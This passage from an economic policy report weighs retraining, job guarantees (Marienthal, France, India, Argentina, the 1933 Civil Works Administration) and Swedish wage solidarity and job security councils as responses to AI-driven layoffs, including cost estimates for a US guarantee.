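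This doesn't prove that crowding out explains Card and colleagues' result. The difference between 2.7 and 4.3 in the Swedish data could be due to chance, and some of the recession effect may be real. Lock-in does less harm in a slump, and a trainee who finishes as hiring recovers has a better chance of finding work. That better chance depends on the recovery, so it would help a worker laid off in an ordinary downturn more than one whose occupation AI had permanently reduced. Until someone measures the losses to nonparticipants in more recessions, a large effect on participants in a slump is weak evidence that programs lower unemployment.

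### Sweden in the 1990s

Sweden's crisis of the early 1990s tested active policy on a far larger scale than any trial. *Did Active Labour Market Policies Help Sweden Rebound from the Depression* (Forslund and Krueger 2008) calls it the worst shock to the Swedish labor market since the 1930s. Open unemployment, which excludes people in programs, rose from about 2 percent of the labor force in 1990 to about 8 percent three years later. Employment outside the programs fell by 13 percent between 1990 and 1994. The same percentage fall in the United States today would remove about 21 million jobs, or more than 5 million a year, roughly the pace of the very fast scenario for AI. A deep recession caused Sweden's job losses, so they are comparable to losses from AI only in speed and scale.

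Sweden was as well prepared as any country, because it had run large programs for decades and had a national network of employment offices. *Does active labour market policy work?* (Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström, 2002) reports that at the peak in 1994, programs held more than 5 percent of the labor force and cost more than 3 percent of GDP. The same share of the American labor force would be about 8.5 million people. Even so, the programs grew more slowly than unemployment. In the 1970s and 1980s, 40 to 50 percent of all people who were either unemployed or in a program were in a program, and that share fell in the 1990s.

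The government first expanded training and later relied more on subsidized work and work practice. Calmfors and colleagues reviewed the many studies that followed. Training had raised participants' employment and incomes in the 1980s, but most studies of training in the 1990s found no effect or a negative one. One reason was that the number of places grew faster than the supply of good courses. They point to an earlier study in which the average gain in hourly wages fell as training expanded. In a deep recession it was also hard to know which skills employers would need, and people stayed unemployed for a long time whatever they had studied.

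The benefit rules made matters worse because most workers could draw unemployment benefits for no more than 14 months, but joining a program renewed their entitlement. Employment offices systematically used program places to renew people's benefits, so some people took courses mainly to keep an income. Participants also searched for work less than other unemployed people. A country that expands training without giving displaced workers a separate source of income could easily repeat this mistake.

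Subsidized jobs did more for some participants but took work from other people. Most of the statistical studies found that for every 100 places in job-creation programs, employers cut around 60 to 70 ordinary jobs. Surveys of employers and participants suggested 15 to 40, but they can't capture jobs lost at competing firms. In two studies, every 100 public relief jobs in construction displaced 69 to 100 ordinary jobs, while those in health and welfare displaced none that the researchers could detect. Youth programs had some of the highest displacement rates, at 76 percent or more. Programs that most resembled ordinary jobs tended to help participants most, but also to displace the most other work.

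Reverse causation could bias estimates like these, because governments create program places when ordinary jobs disappear. Most of the studies tried to correct for this. Calmfors and colleagues add that Sweden also expanded training as jobs disappeared, yet studies using the same methods found that training crowded out no ordinary jobs. If reverse causation explained the results, training should also have appeared to crowd out jobs.

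They conclude that the programs probably lowered open unemployment but also lowered ordinary employment, and that programs this large were not an efficient way to fight unemployment. They recommend keeping training fairly small in a deep recession and reserving subsidized jobs mainly for the long-term unemployed. Hiring them may be worth the loss of some ordinary jobs, because it keeps them competing for work.

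The conclusion Calmfors and colleagues reached is strong evidence against relying on programs alone, but they judged the policy only by its effect on ordinary employment. They accepted that programs had other aims, such as relieving hardship and reducing inequality. Some studies found that programs kept more people in the labor force, though part of that effect may come from people signing up to renew their benefits. Calmfors and colleagues also warn that rejecting these programs without judging the alternatives just as strictly could lead to worse policy.

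### Training for jobs that employers cannot fill

Supporters of training have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that training can fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. A counselor who helps someone reach a vacancy first may add nothing to output, since another applicant would have done the job. But if a hospital can't find a nurse, training one lets it treat more patients, and it may then hire aides and cleaners to work alongside her. She has taken nobody's job, and the clerical vacancy she would otherwise have applied for is open to someone else.

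The Swedish finding that training crowded out no ordinary jobs supports this less than it seems to, because training in the 1990s also did little to get participants into work. A program that doesn't help its participants find jobs can't take many jobs from other people. Convincing evidence would be training that clearly raised participants' employment without lowering anyone else's. Marc Ferracci, Grégory Jolivet and Gerard van den Berg found that the effect of a French training program shrank as the share of trained jobseekers in the local market rose, which is what we would expect if trainees were competing with each other.

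The argument also fails once the shortage ends. If a region lacks 500 nurses, the first 500 graduates fill empty posts, and the next 500 compete with them for jobs or push down pay. A government can delay this by spreading trainees over many occupations, as long as each has unfilled jobs and enough good teachers. Small sector programs find such openings by working closely with employers. The Swedish government had to find places for more than one worker in twenty when employers were hiring few people and nobody could say where the next shortages would be.

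## Job guarantees and public employment

In the 1990s, Sweden struggled to find vacancies for the people it had trained. A government that hires the unemployed itself doesn't have to find vacancies, but it needs useful work for them, supervisors and money for wages. Under a job guarantee, it needs these for every eligible person who asks for a job.

### How a guarantee works

In most designs the national government pays the wages, because local tax revenue falls in a slump just as more people need the jobs. Cities, nonprofits or specially created firms choose the projects and manage the workers. Everyone gets the same basic wage, usually at or near the legal minimum, and can leave as soon as they find a better job.

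Suppose the federal government guarantees jobs at $15 an hour, and an insurer closes its claims center in a county. Three hundred of its clerks sign up, and federal spending rises without a new law. Two years later a clinic and a warehouse start hiring at $19, 200 people leave the program for them, and spending falls again. Economists who favor the idea call this a buffer stock, after the grain reserves that governments build up when prices are low and sell when prices are high. The buffer empties only if private employers start hiring again at more than the guaranteed wage, as they normally do after a recession. If AI permanently reduced the demand for office work, many of the clerks would stay, and their guaranteed jobs would become a lasting part of the public payroll.

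No country has offered a job to every adult who wants one, and even the closest programs limited who could join.

| Program | Who could join | Pay | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Civil Works Administration, 1933–34 | Unemployed people, up to a quota for each state | Hourly wages, well above relief payments | 4.26 million workers |
| Argentina, Jefes y Jefas, from 2002 | Unemployed heads of household with children | 150 pesos a month, below the minimum wage | About 2 million workers |
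| India, rural guarantee, 2005–2026 | Any rural household, for up to 100 days of manual work a year | Official daily wage | About 75 million households in a year |
| France, zero long-term unemployment areas, from 2016 | Residents out of work for more than a year | Minimum wage | About 4,000 workers |
| Austria, Marienthal, 2020–24 | Residents out of work for at least nine months | Minimum agreed by unions and employers | 112 eligible people |

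A waiting period, as in France and Austria, keeps out people who would soon find work anyway. But in a fast wave of AI layoffs, a guarantee that starts after a year would leave people without a guaranteed job when the shock was at its worst. Dropping the waiting period would solve that, but it would also give many of the jobs to people who didn't need them.

### Employment during the program and employment afterward

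People often confuse a job program's effect on employment while it runs with its effect after it ends. Suppose a city gives 100 laid-off people jobs for a year. Halfway through, all 100 are working, compared with 40 of 100 similar people outside the program, so the effect is 60 percentage points. A year after the jobs end, 58 of the participants and 60 of the others have work, so the effect is minus 2 points.

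In Card and colleagues' review, public jobs programs did poorly at improving participants' later employment at every follow-up date. While the jobs last, however, absorption depends on how many people they employ who would otherwise be out of work. A city that closes the program after one year has paid for about 60 extra person-years of work and little else. That may be good value if private hiring has recovered by then and poor value if it hasn't.

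### The Marienthal trial

From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, Austria, who had been unemployed for nine months or more. The municipality includes Marienthal, a settlement famous among sociologists for a 1933 study of how the closure of its factory affected residents. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the program, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

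Participants started with about eight weeks of counseling and training. The employment service then tried to place them with ordinary employers, paying all of the participants' labor costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. Anyone it could not place got a job offer from a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry. Participants also proposed projects, including a furniture workshop and a bike trail. Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found jobs: 45 in the social enterprise, 22 with subsidized employers and 13 in unsubsidized work. Participants could turn down an offer without losing benefits, but nobody who finished the training and got an offer did.

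Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by age, education, health and similar traits, then randomly chose who in each pair would start four months earlier. By February 2021, the early group had been employed for 53 percent of the days since October, compared with 6 percent for the late group. Their income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the late group. They also reported higher wellbeing, more activity in their days and more recognition from other people. Their physical health and attitudes to risk did not change, which is reassuring because participants trying to please interviewers would probably have reported improvements there too. Only about 20 people in each group answered the survey questions, so the wellbeing results are less certain than the employment results.

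To follow people for longer, Kasy and Lehner compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Over three and a half years, participants spent 771 days in work and the others 216. Nearly all of the 555 extra days were in subsidized jobs, and only about 38 were outside the program. Participants spent 198 days in ordinary employment, compared with 169 for the others, and 17 days in self-employment, compared with 8. The program did very well on the first measure of success and at best slightly well on the second. Kasy and Lehner think the fair comparison is with welfare payments, since the aim was to end long-term unemployment in the town rather than to prepare people for private jobs.

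To test for crowding out, the study compared the town with a weighted mix of similar municipalities. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1 percent of working-age people, and short-term unemployment did not rise systematically. If every guaranteed job had destroyed an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen by about half, enough for the study to detect. The study could have missed partial crowding out, such as the 60 to 70 jobs lost per 100 places in Sweden. Total unemployment fell by an estimated 1 percentage point or so, which could be due to chance.

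People might also stop searching for work and wait for a guaranteed job, but in Gramatneusiedl, people who had been unemployed for less than nine months found work faster than those in the comparison towns.

The budget was €29,841 per participant per year (Lehner 2023), much of which replaced benefits that the state would have paid anyway. Over the whole period, public spending per eligible person was €1,092 a month, compared with €850 in the other towns, and the difference disappeared after the first 18 months. The trial is good evidence that a guarantee can put long-term unemployed people to work without great expense in a country with generous benefits. It doesn't show much about whether this would work at a larger scale, since one experienced contractor was responsible for about a hundred people.

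### France: permanent jobs and slow growth

France's program, Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée (areas with zero long-term unemployment), started in ten places in 2016. In each area, a local committee lists people who have been out of work for more than a year and want a job. A specially created firm hires them on permanent contracts, regardless of their skills, for whatever hours they choose. The firm may do only work that no local business already does, such as repairing goods for resale, helping elderly people and reducing food waste.

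Batut, Daviot and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation d'impact et analyse coût-bénéfices de la seconde vague*, matched these workers with similar people in similar places. They estimate that without the program, 77 percent of the workers would not have had a job when they joined, and 62 percent would not have had one two years later. Both estimates count the program's own jobs as employment. Average monthly income rose from about €700 to €1,500. The study found no significant effect on other residents.

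They also compared the program with France's older temporary workshops for people far from employment. After two years, participants in the new program were 40 percentage points more likely to be working, but the workshops did somewhat better at moving people into unsubsidized jobs. A permanent contract in a protected firm gives people little reason to leave. The latest reform tries to address this by letting workers suspend the contract while they train or move into a lasting job.

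The jobs did not pay for themselves, although campaigners had promised they would because long-term unemployment was already costing the state up to €18,000 per person per year. Batut and colleagues put the savings and extra tax revenue at €8,093 per person in the first year, about half of the main wage subsidy and less than half of the total cost. *L'expérimentation « Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée »* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, puts public spending at €28,000 a year per full-time job. Puissat's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales* (2026), a report to the French Senate, cites a scientific committee's figure of €26,600, which leaves out management costs and indirect subsidies.

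The firms' subsidized workforce grew slowly, from the equivalent of 193 full-time workers in 2017 to 600 in 2021 and 1,635 in 2023. The auditors concluded that the approach works locally but depends so heavily on committed local people that only a limited number of places could copy it.

### India and Argentina

India's Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year, but officials often turned people away. Using survey data from 2009–10, Puja Dutta, Martin Ravallion and colleagues found that about 44 percent of households that wanted work under the act did not get it. Rationing was often most severe in poor states, where demand was highest.

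The best evidence on how the program affected private work comes from a reform that improved how it ran. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, studied a lottery that decided which places got the reform first. According to an earlier draft, the lottery covered 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each, large enough to capture effects on whole local economies. Participating households' earnings rose by 14 percent and poverty fell by 26 percent. About 86 percent of the extra income came from outside the program. Private wages rose, and the number of non-farm businesses grew rapidly.

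This is the opposite of the Swedish result. One reason may be that landowners in an Indian village have the power to hold wages below what workers are worth to them, so a better alternative can raise pay without reducing employment. Extra local spending also helped. American employers of paralegals and analysts probably have less of that power, so the Indian result only weakly supports expecting private office jobs to survive a generous guarantee.

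A successor law repealed the act on July 1, 2026, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which PIB, the Indian government's press office, published beforehand. The new law raises the entitlement to 125 days. But each state now gets a fixed allocation instead of funding that rises with demand, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, and state governments share the cost, as Outlook Money reports. The government set aside an interim 957 billion rupees, or roughly $10 billion, for the start (Onmanorama 2026). A state that reaches its allocation must either find more money itself or turn people away, so people could get less work despite the larger entitlement.

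Argentina's Jefes y Jefas de Hogar ("heads of household") program shows how quickly a government can enroll people in a crisis. The economy collapsed at the end of 2001, and unemployment passed 21 percent the next May. The government offered 150 pesos a month, three-quarters of the minimum wage, for at least 20 hours a week of community work, training or a job with a private firm. About 2 million people joined within a year, and the program cost around 1 percent of GDP.

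Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion estimated that Jefes cut unemployment by about 2.5 percentage points. That is much less than the program's size would suggest, because about half the participants, most of them women, would otherwise not have been looking for work. Critics say the program was poorly targeted, since it was meant for unemployed breadwinners. Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at Bard College and a leading advocate of job guarantees, sees these women's participation as a sign of how many people want paid work but have given up on finding it. As the economy recovered, the government moved many of the remaining participants to family benefits and a training allowance.

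### Four million jobs in ten weeks

The strongest evidence that public employment can expand quickly comes from the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Civil Works Administration on November 9, 1933, and by mid-January it employed 4.26 million people, about 8 percent of the labor force. The same share of today's labor force would be about 14 million people.

Roughly 2 million of the workers had transferred from existing relief projects, so new hires in those ten weeks were closer to 2.2 million. This is still equivalent to about 7 million today, more than the 5 million jobs lost each year in the very fast scenario.

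Hopkins managed this by taking over existing state and local relief offices and picking simple projects. Crews repaired roads, schools and playgrounds, mostly with hand tools. He filled about half the jobs without asking whether applicants were poor, which saved weeks of interviews. Some of the work was of little value, and newspapers made fun of men raking leaves.

The Civil Works Administration closed almost as fast as it had opened. Roosevelt worried about its cost, which came to nearly $1 billion, and about creating a permanent class of government dependents. Employers in the South complained that its wages were too high. Administrators cut hours in January, started layoffs in February and shut the program at the end of March 1934. Some workers went back to relief projects with lower pay and a means test. Unemployment that year was still above 20 percent, so Roosevelt stopped funding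 the program before regular employers had absorbed its workers.

No modern American program has come close to that pace. After the 2008 financial crisis, states used emergency welfare money to place about 260,000 people in subsidized jobs over about a year and a half. Hopkins hired mostly for physical work and did not have to follow modern safety and procurement rules or run background checks. A government could suspend some rules in an emergency, but few parents would want it to skip background checks on childcare workers.

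### Public jobs for displaced office workers

The first problem is that guaranteed jobs pay much less than professional work. The Marienthal wage of around €1,500 a month was less than half of the town's average of €3,308. That was a raise for people living on benefits, but an analyst who took it would lose most of her salary. In the United States, a guaranteed full-time job at $15 an hour would pay $31,200 a year, about half of what a typical paralegal earns. Most professionals would not take such a job until they had spent their savings looking for something better.

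Finding suitable work for displaced office workers is a harder problem. Most French participants had not finished high school, and the projects suited them. Office workers could do more skilled work, and there are some precedents from the 1930s. The Civil Works Administration paid about 50,000 teachers and hired unemployed architects to measure and draw historic buildings for a survey that still exists. Today's equivalents might be tutoring, helping elderly people deal with banks and hospitals, visiting isolated people, or inspecting rental housing.

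The desk work that governments most obviously need, such as clearing backlogs of permits and benefit claims, is work that AI does well. If a city hired 500 former clerks to process claims by hand, they would know that software could do it much faster, and they might not get the benefits that Marienthal participants reported, such as recognition from others. That leaves mostly personal and physical services, such as dementia care, and not everyone who was good at processing insurance claims will be good at those.

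Supervision is a constraint that this group might ease. At one supervisor for every ten workers, a million places would need 100,000 supervisors, and displaced project managers, accountants and personnel officers have much of the experience required. A wave of AI job losses would therefore supply its own administrators, unlike the factory closures of the 1980s. These administrators would still need an organization to join. In 1933, Hopkins could use one that had already been running relief projects for months.

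### What a million places would cost

In October 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee paying at least $25 an hour through locally run jobs (Main Street Independent, *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee*, 2026). A bill from September 2026 would tax AI tokens, the small units of text in which companies meter the use of their models. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

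At Pressley's wage of $25 an hour, a full-time year of 2,080 hours costs $52,000 in wages. The example below adds 25 percent of wages for employer taxes and benefits and another 25 percent for supervision, materials and administration. It also assumes that 700,000 of the million participants would otherwise be jobless. Each of them would pay back about $12,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share, and would save the government about $6,000 in unemployment benefits, food aid and health coverage. The other 300,000 would have paid similar taxes in private jobs, so they add nothing to the savings.

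| Yearly cost of one million places | At $15 an hour | At $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $31.2 billion | $52.0 billion |
| Employer taxes and benefits | $7.8 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Supervision, materials, administration | $7.8 billion | $13.0 billion |
| **Gross cost** | **$46.8 billion** | **$78.0 billion** |
| Extra taxes | −$4.4 billion | −$8.4 billion |
| Benefits saved | −$4.2 billion | −$4.2 billion |
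| **Net cost** | **$38.2 billion** | **$65.4 billion** |
| Net cost per additional person in work | $54,600 | $93,400 |

At $25 an hour, the gross cost is about a quarter of 1 percent of GDP, roughly three times the share that the United States spent on all active labor market policy in 2022. The government recovers only 16 percent of it, far less than in Austria or France, mainly because American unemployment benefits are lower and usually run out after six months. If only 400,000 of the million participants would otherwise have been jobless, the net cost rises to $70.8 billion, or $177,000 for each additional person in work.

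Training looks cheaper than a job guarantee per place, but not per additional job. At $13,000 per person and an employment gain of 2.5 percentage points, a government would have to train 28 million people, for $364 billion, to get 700,000 more of them into work. The gain can last for years after the money is spent, whereas the guarantee has to be funded every year. If the training gain lasted five years, the gross cost per extra year of work would be about $104,000, close to the guarantee's $111,000. Training would also return more in taxes later, but it can't put 700,000 more people in work in the first year.

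### The dispute over guarantees

Advocates and critics of a job guarantee agree on most of the cost arithmetic but disagree about how many people would take the jobs. In 2018 Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton proposed a permanent federal guarantee with health insurance and a wage floor high enough to keep a family of four out of poverty. They estimated that it would cost about $56,000 per job, or a little over $540 billion a year for nearly 10 million full-time jobs, before savings on other programs. The same year, Tcherneva and colleagues at the Levy Economics Institute modeled a guarantee paying $15 an hour and estimated a net cost of around 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP.

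Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, objected that a job guarantee at $15 an hour would also attract people who already had jobs at lower pay. Advocates reply that private employers would raise wages to keep them, which is part of the purpose. Both are probably right, and which effect matters more depends on the guaranteed wage. At $25 an hour the problem would be severe, because half of American workers earned less than $23.80 in 2024. Home health aides, whose median pay is $35,800 a year, would gain about 45 percent by switching. A guarantee that paid enough to attract a displaced paralegal would therefore draw workers out of the care jobs that are supposed to employ other displaced people.

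The dispute about inflation also depends on this wage. Tcherneva argues that a fixed wage keeps prices stable because the government never bids workers away from firms, and employers can always hire from the program by paying slightly more. This is reasonable for a wage near the bottom of the market. A wage near the middle would force millions of employers to raise pay, and many would raise prices too. Tcherneva and colleagues' model showed inflation rising by less than one percentage point at its peak, but that was for a $15 wage. The extra spending is less of a concern if AI has pushed millions out of work, since it would replace some of what laid-off workers no longer spend.

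Critics also say that a guarantee wastes labor. Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, has pointed out that useful work ought to continue in good times, but the program is supposed to shrink when private hiring recovers. A school could then lose tutors it still needs. Advocates suggest keeping a list of projects that can start and stop, such as park restoration, though that narrows the choice of work still further. The French experience supports the critics on productivity. The auditors found that the firms had low sales and lost money before subsidies.

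How much this waste matters depends on what the workers would otherwise be doing. In a normal labor market, an accountant who spends two years painting benches could have been doing someone's accounts. If no employer wants an accountant, very little is lost by paying her to paint, so the objection is weakest in the scenario that most worries people about AI. In an intermediate case, where new jobs appear after a year or two, a comfortable public job could delay workers' move into them, so time limits and help with job search would be worth having.

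Finally, critics worry that governments can't end such programs because relief jobs create grateful voters. When the French National Assembly debated in November 2026 whether to make France's program permanent, Océane Godard, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that opponents would be responsible for laying off 4,322 people (ASH's *Territoire zéro chômeur* (2026)). The bill passed by 258 votes to 3 (Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026)) and takes effect in January 2027 (Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026)).

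But the larger programs ended or changed fundamentally. Roosevelt dismissed most of 4 million people within about ten weeks, Argentina wound its program down as private hiring recovered, and India replaced a legal right to work on demand with a program limited by its budget. Even after the French vote, Denis Prost, vice-president of the association behind the program, says in ASH's *TZCLD crée des dynamiques vertueuses* (2026) that 1,200 of its jobs could disappear without secure funding. For someone who has lost a career to AI, a job guarantee that a government can withdraw in one budget may be as serious a problem as one it cannot end.

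Gene Sperling, who directed the White House's National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, makes a broader case for jobs over cash in *On AI* (2026). He objects to a basic income and to newer plans for an "AI dividend", which would pay everyone an equal share of the gains from AI, because they accept high joblessness instead of fighting it. The Marienthal trial gives him some support, since participants gained more than income. But a small-town trial with about 20 people in each group can't show whether millions of former professionals would value a public job at half their old pay more than the same money without the job.

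## Wage solidarity and the Swedish way of moving workers

Around 1950, Sweden's strongest firms couldn't find enough workers, while weaker firms survived by paying less. Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, Swedish economists at LO, the confederation of blue-collar unions, wanted the unions to push workers out of the weak firms and into the strong ones. A job guarantee addresses the opposite situation, in which private employers don't want the workers.

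They used wage solidarity, which is collective bargaining that sets equal pay for similar work, however profitable the employer is. A later, more ambitious form also narrows pay gaps between different kinds of work.

### The Rehn-Meidner model

The unions had two problems, according to slides by the economist Lennart Erixon, Erixon (2013). They wanted open unemployment below 3 percent without inflation, and fast growth with small differences in income. In a boom, profitable firms bid up wages, other unions demand the same raises, and prices follow. Rehn and Meidner proposed to break this cycle in four steps:

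1. Unions and employers negotiate one rate for each kind of work across the whole country.
2. Firms that can't afford the rate become more productive or close. Firms that could have paid more keep the difference and have a reason to expand.
3. Active labor market programs retrain workers from the closed firms, pay their moving costs and match them with vacancies.
4. The government keeps budgets tight, mainly by taxing consumer goods. Lower profits leave firms less room to outbid each other for workers, and weak firms can't survive by raising prices.

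The government could still spend more in a recession, but in normal times it would address local unemployment with local programs instead of raising demand everywhere.

Suppose two firms each employ 100 people who do similar work. After the cost of materials and equipment, a worker produces $150 a day at the strong firm and $105 at the weak one. The strong firm pays $130 a day and the weak firm $90. The strong firm could create another 100 jobs that would each produce $125 a day, but at its current wage it would lose money on them.

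Now the unions negotiate $110 for everyone. The weak firm would lose $5 a day on each worker, so it closes. The strong firm can now make $15 a day on each new job. The result depends on how many people it hires.

| Per day | Before | Strong firm hires all 100 | Strong firm hires 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Output | $25,500 | $27,500 | $21,250 |
| Wages | $22,000 | $22,000 | $16,500 |
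| Profits of both firms | $3,500 | $5,500 | $4,750 |

If the strong firm hires all 100 workers, the two firms' combined output rises by $2,000 a day. If it hires fewer than 84, combined output falls. The policy deliberately speeds up job displacement, so it works only if strong firms hire workers nearly as fast as weak firms lay them off. Retraining and moving grants can shorten the time between jobs only if there are jobs to fill.

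The table also shows a political problem. Total wages stay at $22,000, so all the extra output goes to the strong firm's owners, whose profits rise from $2,000 to $5,500. The strong firm's original workers earn $20 a day less than before. In a growing economy they would get smaller raises instead of a pay cut, but they would still give up money so that other workers could earn more.

### What happened to pay and jobs

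Employers, not unions, pushed for the first central agreement, which they signed with LO in 1952. By 1956 LO's leaders had come to see central bargaining as a way to achieve wage solidarity. *Wage Policy and Restructuring* (Edin and Topel 1997) found that pay gaps then shrank by every available measure. In 1968 a Swedish man at the 90th percentile of hourly pay earned about 2.6 times as much as a man at the 10th. By 1984 the ratio was about 2.0. In the United States it rose from about 2.9 to about 4.1.

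Bargaining was only part of the reason Swedish wages became more equal. *The Swedish Wage Structure* (Edin and Holmlund 1993) found that supply and demand explain much of the change, since the number of educated workers was growing quickly. But wage differences between union contracts fell by two-thirds between 1965 and 1972, which Edin and Topel consider too fast for the market alone to explain.

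Workers moved as Rehn and Meidner had predicted. Farming, forestry and textiles shrank, and better-paid industries grew. Men of every age changed industries, not just young people choosing different first jobs. Between 1970 and 1990, an industry whose pay rose by an extra 10 percent lost roughly 5 to 7 percent of its jobs. Steven Davis and Magnus Henrekson compared Sweden with the United States in *Wage-Setting Institutions as Industrial Policy* and also concluded that central bargaining strongly influenced which industries employed people.

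Sweden's unemployment stayed at around 2 percent through the late 1960s and early 1970s, mainly because few people became unemployed. Edin and Topel found that active programs played only a minor role in keeping it low. Before 1975, retraining and relief jobs together never held more than 2 percent of the labor force, and training alone averaged about 0.5 percent.

Public employers accounted for 96 percent of the growth in women's employment between 1971 and 1984. Public jobs were less important for men, and Edin and Topel suggest another explanation. Central agreements held skilled workers' pay below what firms would have offered, so manufacturers earned extra profit on each engineer or machinist. This encouraged them to build more plants, which also needed less-skilled workers, so demand for those workers grew even as their pay rose.

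Some of those who moved were probably worse off. A logger in northern Sweden might have accepted low pay to stay near his family, until higher wages put his employer out of business and he had to move south. By the early 1970s, resentment of these "moving van" policies had led the government to put more effort into keeping jobs in the regions.

### Did equal pay raise productivity?

The evidence is better for equal pay across firms than for equal pay across skills. *Wage Dispersion and Productive Efficiency* (Hibbs and Locking 2000) found that smaller pay gaps between industries helped productivity, but found no benefit from smaller gaps within workplaces. Later statistical checks suggest that the finding on industries is fragile. *Pay Inequality* (Moene and Wallerstein 1997) supports that finding in theory, showing that central bargaining can raise profits and bring in more new plants.

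But the timing fits this account poorly. Molinder's *Wage differentials, economic restructuring and the solidaristic wage policy in Sweden* uses new wage data and finds that pay gaps were stable until the late 1960s, then narrowed in the 1970s, when growth and structural change were slowing. Sweden's fastest modernization therefore came mostly before the pay compression that supposedly caused it. Lundborg found that wider pay differences within professions contributed to Sweden's strong performance in the late 1990s.

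Narrower pay gaps also reduced the reward for learning a skill. Swedish college graduates earned almost 50 percent more than high school graduates in 1968, but only about 20 percent more in the early 1980s. Over the same period, the share of men aged 20 to 24 in education fell by almost half. This is a problem for a policy that relies on retraining, because fewer people will study for a better job if it hardly pays more.

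### The quarrel over profits

By the 1970s many union members objected that their wage restraint was making the owners of strong firms rich. To address this, Meidner proposed in 1975 that large firms issue new shares worth 20 percent of their yearly profits to wage-earner funds, which unions would control. If a firm earned 10 percent a year on its capital, the funds would gain about 2 percent of its value each year and own a majority after about 35 years. The money would stay in the firm, which could keep investing it.

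Business owners saw this as a slow takeover, and tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, paid for by a tax on profits and a payroll charge. A center-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election.

Central bargaining was already failing. In 1983 the engineering employers, who included Volvo and Saab, made a separate agreement with Metall, the metalworkers' union. The employers said the central agreements underpaid skilled workers and made them hard to recruit. Edin and Topel argue that this was a delayed effect of the system, since low pay for skill had discouraged people from acquiring it. But their measure of skill shortages rose little before jumping in the early 1980s, so something else must have contributed. Richard Freeman and Robert Gibbons blame the growth of white-collar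 unions, which left LO unable to promise wage restraint for the whole country.

The last central agreement dates from 1987, and the employers' federation closed its bargaining unit in 1990, according to *Wage Determination and Employment in Sweden Since the Early 1990s*. Pay gaps then widened again. Nordström Skans, Edin and Holmlund found in *Wage Dispersion Between and Within Plants* that the whole increase between 1985 and 2000 came from growing differences between workplaces, the kind of gap that equal pay for equal work was meant to close.

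Sweden never fully tested the original model. *The Rehn-Meidner Model in Sweden* (Erixon 2008) explains that the country did not apply it consistently even in the model's best years, from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, and that governments later gave up tight budgets. When Sweden greatly expanded its programs in the 1990s, it lacked the growing firms that the model relied on.

### Job security councils

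Some of the institutions from that period survive. White-collar unions found the public employment service inadequate for their members, so in the 1970s they and employers set up a job security council, an organization that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Blue-collar workers in private firms got a similar council, TSL, in 2004. By 2018 the councils covered about 60 percent of the labor force. Employers typically fund them with around 0.3 percent of their wage bill, whether or not they lay anyone off.

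Suppose a factory gives 40 people notice. The employer and the union apply to TSL together, so the workers don't have to. Each worker can then see a personal coach, who helps them identify their skills, write applications and prepare for interviews. The coach has no power to cut anyone's benefits. In one sample, more than 85 percent of the workers started coaching before their last day at the old job. In the years up to 2012, TSL paid about $2,500 per person for the coaching, and workers typically met their coach three times.

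In October 2022 the government began to help fund the system and extended basic help to people without a collective agreement. *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, a February 2026 follow-up by Kammarkollegiet, the responsible agency, counts about 37,000 people a year who start this help because they are losing a job. The same share of the American labor force would be about 1.1 million people, more than twice as many as take part in WIOA's streams for low-income adults and dislocated workers.

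About half of those laid off for lack of work never became unemployed. Among those who became unemployed and then found work or started studying, the median time without work was about three months. Around 20 percent of everyone who started receiving help were unemployed a year later. The councils' own records cover outcomes until a case closed or reached 12 months.

| Outcome | Share of participants, by starting quarter |
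|---|---|
| Permanent job | 37–41% |
| Temporary job | 13–16% |
| Studies | 5–7% |
| Own business | 2–3% |
| Still receiving help after 12 months | 19–25% |

These results are good, but the coaching may not have caused them. Most participants had held permanent jobs, and such people often find work on their own. Some of those who never became unemployed had retired or gone on sick leave. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, reports that 74 percent of those helped by TRR, the white-collar council, found a job or another solution, but this figure doesn't show that the coaching was the cause either.

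*Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) was the first attempt to measure the effect of TSL's help. Workers qualified only after twelve months with employers in the scheme, so Andersson compared people just above and just below that limit. The help had no detectable effect on whether they became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or what they earned. It did seem to lead to steadier work, since those who got help were about 43 percentage points more likely to find a job that lasted at least 18 months.

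The study's margin of error for the chance of becoming unemployed runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 37, so the help could have done considerable good or harm. The 43-point gain is implausibly large for a few meetings with a coach. The workers near the limit were 32 years old on average and had changed jobs recently, so they probably needed less help than a 55-year-old woman who had spent twenty years with one insurer.

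The councils can quickly help more people when one employer fails. In Skellefteå, a northern town where the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt, 210 residents started receiving help in 2023 and 2,104 in the first half of 2025. The 2025 figure was almost 5 percent of the town's working-age population. The rest of Sweden wasn't seeing similar job losses, so this doesn't show that the councils could cope with a national wave of layoffs.

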